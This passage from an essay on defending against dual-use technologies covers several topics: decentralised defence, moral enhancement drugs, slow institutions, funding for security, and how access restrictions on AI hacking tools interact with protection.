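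The proposal is a form of differential technological development, but Buterin puts more weight on who controls the defence. He distrusts protection that depends on a central authority, because whoever runs it can turn it against the people it protects. That objection would apply to Bostrom's Panopticon, even though it is defensive in one sense. Air filters avoid the problem because each school can install its own and nobody can use them against the pupils.

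Nielsen's objection that people can't agree on which technologies are protective applies here too. Strong encryption protects a bank's customers from thieves, but it also hides a gang's messages from the police. Buterin's approach works best for things like air filters, which are almost useless in an attack, and much useful work on them remains to be done. It helps less where no defence is in sight, and Buterin doesn't rely on defence alone. In a follow-up in January 2025, he suggested that governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two if AI became too dangerous, to give people time to prepare.

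### Changing people's motives

Persson and Savulescu want to reduce the number of people who would misuse powerful tools. They argue that humanity urgently needs moral enhancement, which means improving people's motives, and that drugs or genetic treatment might help if researchers can find safe ones. *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, by Carter and Gordon, lists candidates such as oxytocin, a hormone that one experiment linked to trust, and propranolol, a heart drug that another linked to weaker racial bias.

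Harris objects that such treatment would cost people their freedom to do wrong, which he thinks may be more precious than life. Douglas (2011), in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, answers with the example of a judge who grew up among racists and takes a drug to weaken a bias he knows he has. The drug removes something that interfered with his judgement, so it is hard to see what freedom he has lost. Douglas adds that a bystander should stop a murder even though this limits the murderer's freedom. Both points are persuasive, but the judge chose his treatment, and forcing a drug on someone who has done nothing wrong is much harder to defend.

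Harris also doubts that the treatment could be precise enough. Aggression can lead to murder, but it can also help someone stop an assault. Douglas accepts that emotions would need fine-tuning, but replies that doctors use many blunt treatments cautiously instead of giving them up. He takes more seriously the danger that people will use the technology to serve bad moral beliefs. In 1969 the physiologist José Delgado hoped that electrical stimulation of the brain would produce a "less cruel, happier, and better man". Within months, other scientists were defending its use to put down civil rights riots. Technology for changing motives is therefore dual-use as well.

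The most serious problem is feasibility. In 2015 Gideon Nave and colleagues reviewed the research on oxytocin and found no reliable evidence that it makes people more trusting. Even if a drug worked, someone planning mass murder is unlikely to volunteer to take it. Ordinary people may not want it either. Douglas cites a survey about enhancing 19 traits, in which people were least willing to enhance empathy and kindness. A compulsory programme might reach more people, but Harris's objection about freedom would apply to it most strongly.

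Carter and Gordon question whether moral and cognitive enhancement are separate aims, because wisdom is part of both. If they aren't, making people wiser would be less dangerous than Persson and Savulescu fear. But a drug that only improved memory would not make a poisoner wise. Moral enhancement looks more promising against everyday prejudice and indifference than against the rare people who want a catastrophe.

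### Slow institutions and fast tools

Most of these measures need laws, budgets or public agreement, and Nielsen worries that institutions will build such defences more slowly than technology produces new threats. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the length of hacking tasks that AI could complete alone was doubling every 4.7 months in February 2026. At that rate, it grows almost sixfold in a year, and a hospital may wait about that long for its next budget.

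Institutions have coped with dangerous technologies before. *Brief remarks on some of my creative interests* (Nielsen, 2023) gives the example of the ozone layer, which governments agreed to protect by phasing out the chemicals that were destroying it. Nielsen observes that worse threats have tended to produce stronger responses. But governments signed the main treaty in 1987, 13 years after chemists published the warning. That delay was tolerable because the damage was gradual and the chemicals came from a limited number of factories. Nielsen doubts that this process is enough once individuals can easily make something catastrophic, and he is right that people can learn from disasters only if they survive the first one.

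Speed matters less for defences that don't depend on knowing the threat. A school can install air filters, and a hospital can set up backups, years before anyone creates the germ or malware these defences protect against. But it is hard to get someone to pay for them that far in advance.

### Who pays, and who is left out?

Companies pay for safety when their own customers would suffer visibly without it. Nielsen notes that airline deaths per passenger have fallen about fiftyfold in 50 years, and few people would fly with an airline whose planes kept crashing. He thinks markets do worse when the harm takes decades to appear or affects people other than the customers.

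The owners of the cameras that Mirai took over, for example, hardly noticed, because the cameras went on working while they attacked other people's websites. Neither buyers nor manufacturers had much reason to pay for better security. Britain banned easily guessed default passwords on such devices in 2024, more than seven years after Mirai, and the ban doesn't cover cameras people already own.

Open-source software has a similar problem, since volunteers maintain much of it and companies use it for free. If Anthropic had split its $4 million in donations equally among the 680 projects that had received its reports by November, each would have got less than $6,000. The company later added $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, but the credits pay for use of the model and don't give volunteers more time.

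The largest software companies got Mythos Preview first, which is defensible because billions of people use their products. But in June, when about 200 organisations had access, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools. A small clinic outside the programme benefits if its suppliers fix their software and the clinic installs the updates. If it doesn't install them, it may be worse off, because attackers can study a published fix to find the flaw in the old version.

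### Combining protection with restrictions

The better the protection against attacks, the fewer successful attacks a restriction prevents. If a restriction stops a share *a* of attacks and protection stops a share *b* of the rest, a share (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*) succeeds. Suppose there would be 1,000 attacks, and a restriction would stop half of them. If protection stops 10% of attacks, the restriction cuts the number that succeed from 900 to 450. If protection stops 99%, the restriction cuts the number from 10 to 5, which may well be too small a benefit to justify what honest users give up.

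A restriction is therefore more valuable when protection is weak, and good protection can replace it. Governments concentrate on controlling uranium and plutonium because nobody knows how to make a city withstand a nuclear bomb. Compilers are very hard to control, so nearly all the effort has to go into making software safer. The formula somewhat overstates how well the two measures work together when both mainly stop amateurs, because the skilled attackers who get around the restriction are also the most likely to get past the protection.

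Restricting a model to defenders for a while can also give them time to put protections in place, and rivals can make that period longer or shorter. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot said it had removed hacking-related material from the training of its newest open model while keeping general coding skills. It did not want to publish a model more capable at hacking than any that existed, as *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports.

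But a restriction can also take tools away from defenders. The same article describes draft Chinese export controls that would ban exports of technology for generating malware with AI and restrict AI tools for discovering vulnerabilities. The ban would do little harm to defenders, but the limits on vulnerability tools could make it harder for a hospital abroad to find flaws in its own software.
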